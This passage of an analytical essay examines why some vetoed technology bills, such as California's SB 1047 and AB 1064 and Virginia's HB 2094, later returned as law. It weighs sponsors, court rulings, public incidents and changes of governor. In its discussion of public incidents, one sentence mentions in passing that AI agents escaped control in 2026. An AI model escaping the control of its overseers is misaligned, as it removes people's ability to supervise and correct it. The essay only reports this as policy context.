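Successor laws also make old vetoes easier to find, because the legislative analysis of a new bill often describes the vetoed version. If the bill never returned, there is no such analysis. Promises that were followed by a new law may also be easier to find, since reporters are more likely to quote a governor's promise when they expect to write about the subject again.

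The difference between famous and obscure bills may be smaller in California than in Congress, because California's legislators pass so many bills that minor ones get another chance. The bills Newsom signed in 2019 after Brown's vetoes included ones on smoke alarms in manufactured housing and injuries to service dogs.

Some of the 21 vetoes, however, are too recent for a replacement to have arrived, which biases the count of replacements downward. By December 5, 2026, only 69 days had passed since Newsom vetoed the ban on selling sensitive data, and only 15 since Hochul vetoed the bill on AI warnings.

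### What accompanied a replacement

Most of the successor laws had a persistent sponsor. Leno wrote four bills on electronic searches, the last of which became law. On the day of the SB 1047 veto, a co-sponsor promised in a California State Senate press release to keep "advocating fiercely for AI safety in California". Wiener introduced SB 53 a few months later.

But legislators who reintroduce vetoed bills often fail again. Aguiar-Curry has tried three times to restrict driverless trucks and delivery vehicles. The Teamsters, who have given at least $2.7 million to legislators' campaigns since 2015, told CalMatters that they would keep bringing the bill back until this governor or the next one signed it. Aguiar-Curry denied that the donations influenced her. Newsom has also vetoed similar bills on the diversity of the governor's appointees six times in a row.

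Vetoed bills were easiest to replace when the objection was narrow, as with SB 980, where one exemption was enough. When the objection was broader, legislators usually had to give up more of the bill. The exception is SB 178, which Brown signed even though it was stronger than Leno's earlier location bill, to which he had objected broadly.

A court ruling can help or hurt a bill. *Riley* came 16 months before Brown signed SB 178 and probably made it easier for him to sign. The ruling against California's children's code gave Scott a reason to veto Vermont's children's code bill.

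Only AB 1064 had a ballot measure behind it, but Newsom had also promised a replacement, and the companies faced lawsuits. Because this is a single case with several possible causes, nobody can say how much the measure contributed to the outcome.

Public incidents have only sometimes helped bills become law. Snowden's disclosures and the events in Ferguson helped SB 178 pass. Newsom vetoed the second driverless truck bill even after the Cruise robotaxi accident, and the escapes of AI agents in 2026 have not yet led to a new law.

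A new governor seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Nine laws replaced the 11 bills, and the executive who had vetoed the earlier version signed eight of them. The ninth was the children's television law, which George H. W. Bush allowed to take effect without his signature. Virginia still has no successor to HB 2094 under Spanberger, and Massachusetts has not restored the facial recognition limits that Baker opposed. The change of governor seems to have mattered more after Brown's vetoes, since Newsom signed 66 bills in one year whose earlier versions Brown had vetoed. But few of those bills concerned technology, and Newsom may have disagreed with Brown more about labor, health and criminal justice than about technology.

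These cases show that a vetoed bill can return without a promise or a new governor, and that it can fail despite a determined sponsor and a serious accident. They can't show how much any one condition improves a bill's chances, because several were usually present at once. Measuring that would require a random sample of vetoed technology bills, including the forgotten ones, with each condition recorded before the outcome was known.

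### If the executive had signed

A fair judgment of a replacement also depends on what would have happened to the original bill. Courts might have blocked it, or legislators might have weakened it before it took effect.

Brown's veto of SB 914 caused the clearest loss. States can protect privacy more than the US Constitution requires, so the bill's warrant rule was legally safe and would almost certainly have lasted until the Supreme Court applied the same rule nationwide in *Riley*.

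The veto of AB 1064 probably did less harm. Technology companies are now suing over AB 1709, the social media law. They would have had at least as much reason to challenge AB 1064, which came close to a ban, and a judge might have suspended it during the case. SB 1119 sets a looser standard, which gives companies fewer grounds to sue.

The vetoes of AB 316 and AB 2286 have not yet had any effect on the road, because the trucks now being tested have safety drivers. Any loss will begin when the first truck runs with nobody on board.

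HB 2094 might not have lasted, since Colorado replaced the law it was modeled on. The bill would have taken effect in July 2026, 15 months after the veto. Its opponents would have had a full legislative session to weaken it, and Trump's threat to withhold broadband money would have helped them.

SB 1047 would have given its opponents much less time to weaken it before its first duties began in January 2025, three months after Newsom's veto. The Legislature does most of its work between January and September. Lobbyists might well have persuaded legislators to cut the audits before 2026, as they later did with SB 53, but by then the companies would already have written their safety protocols and built the means to shut down their models.
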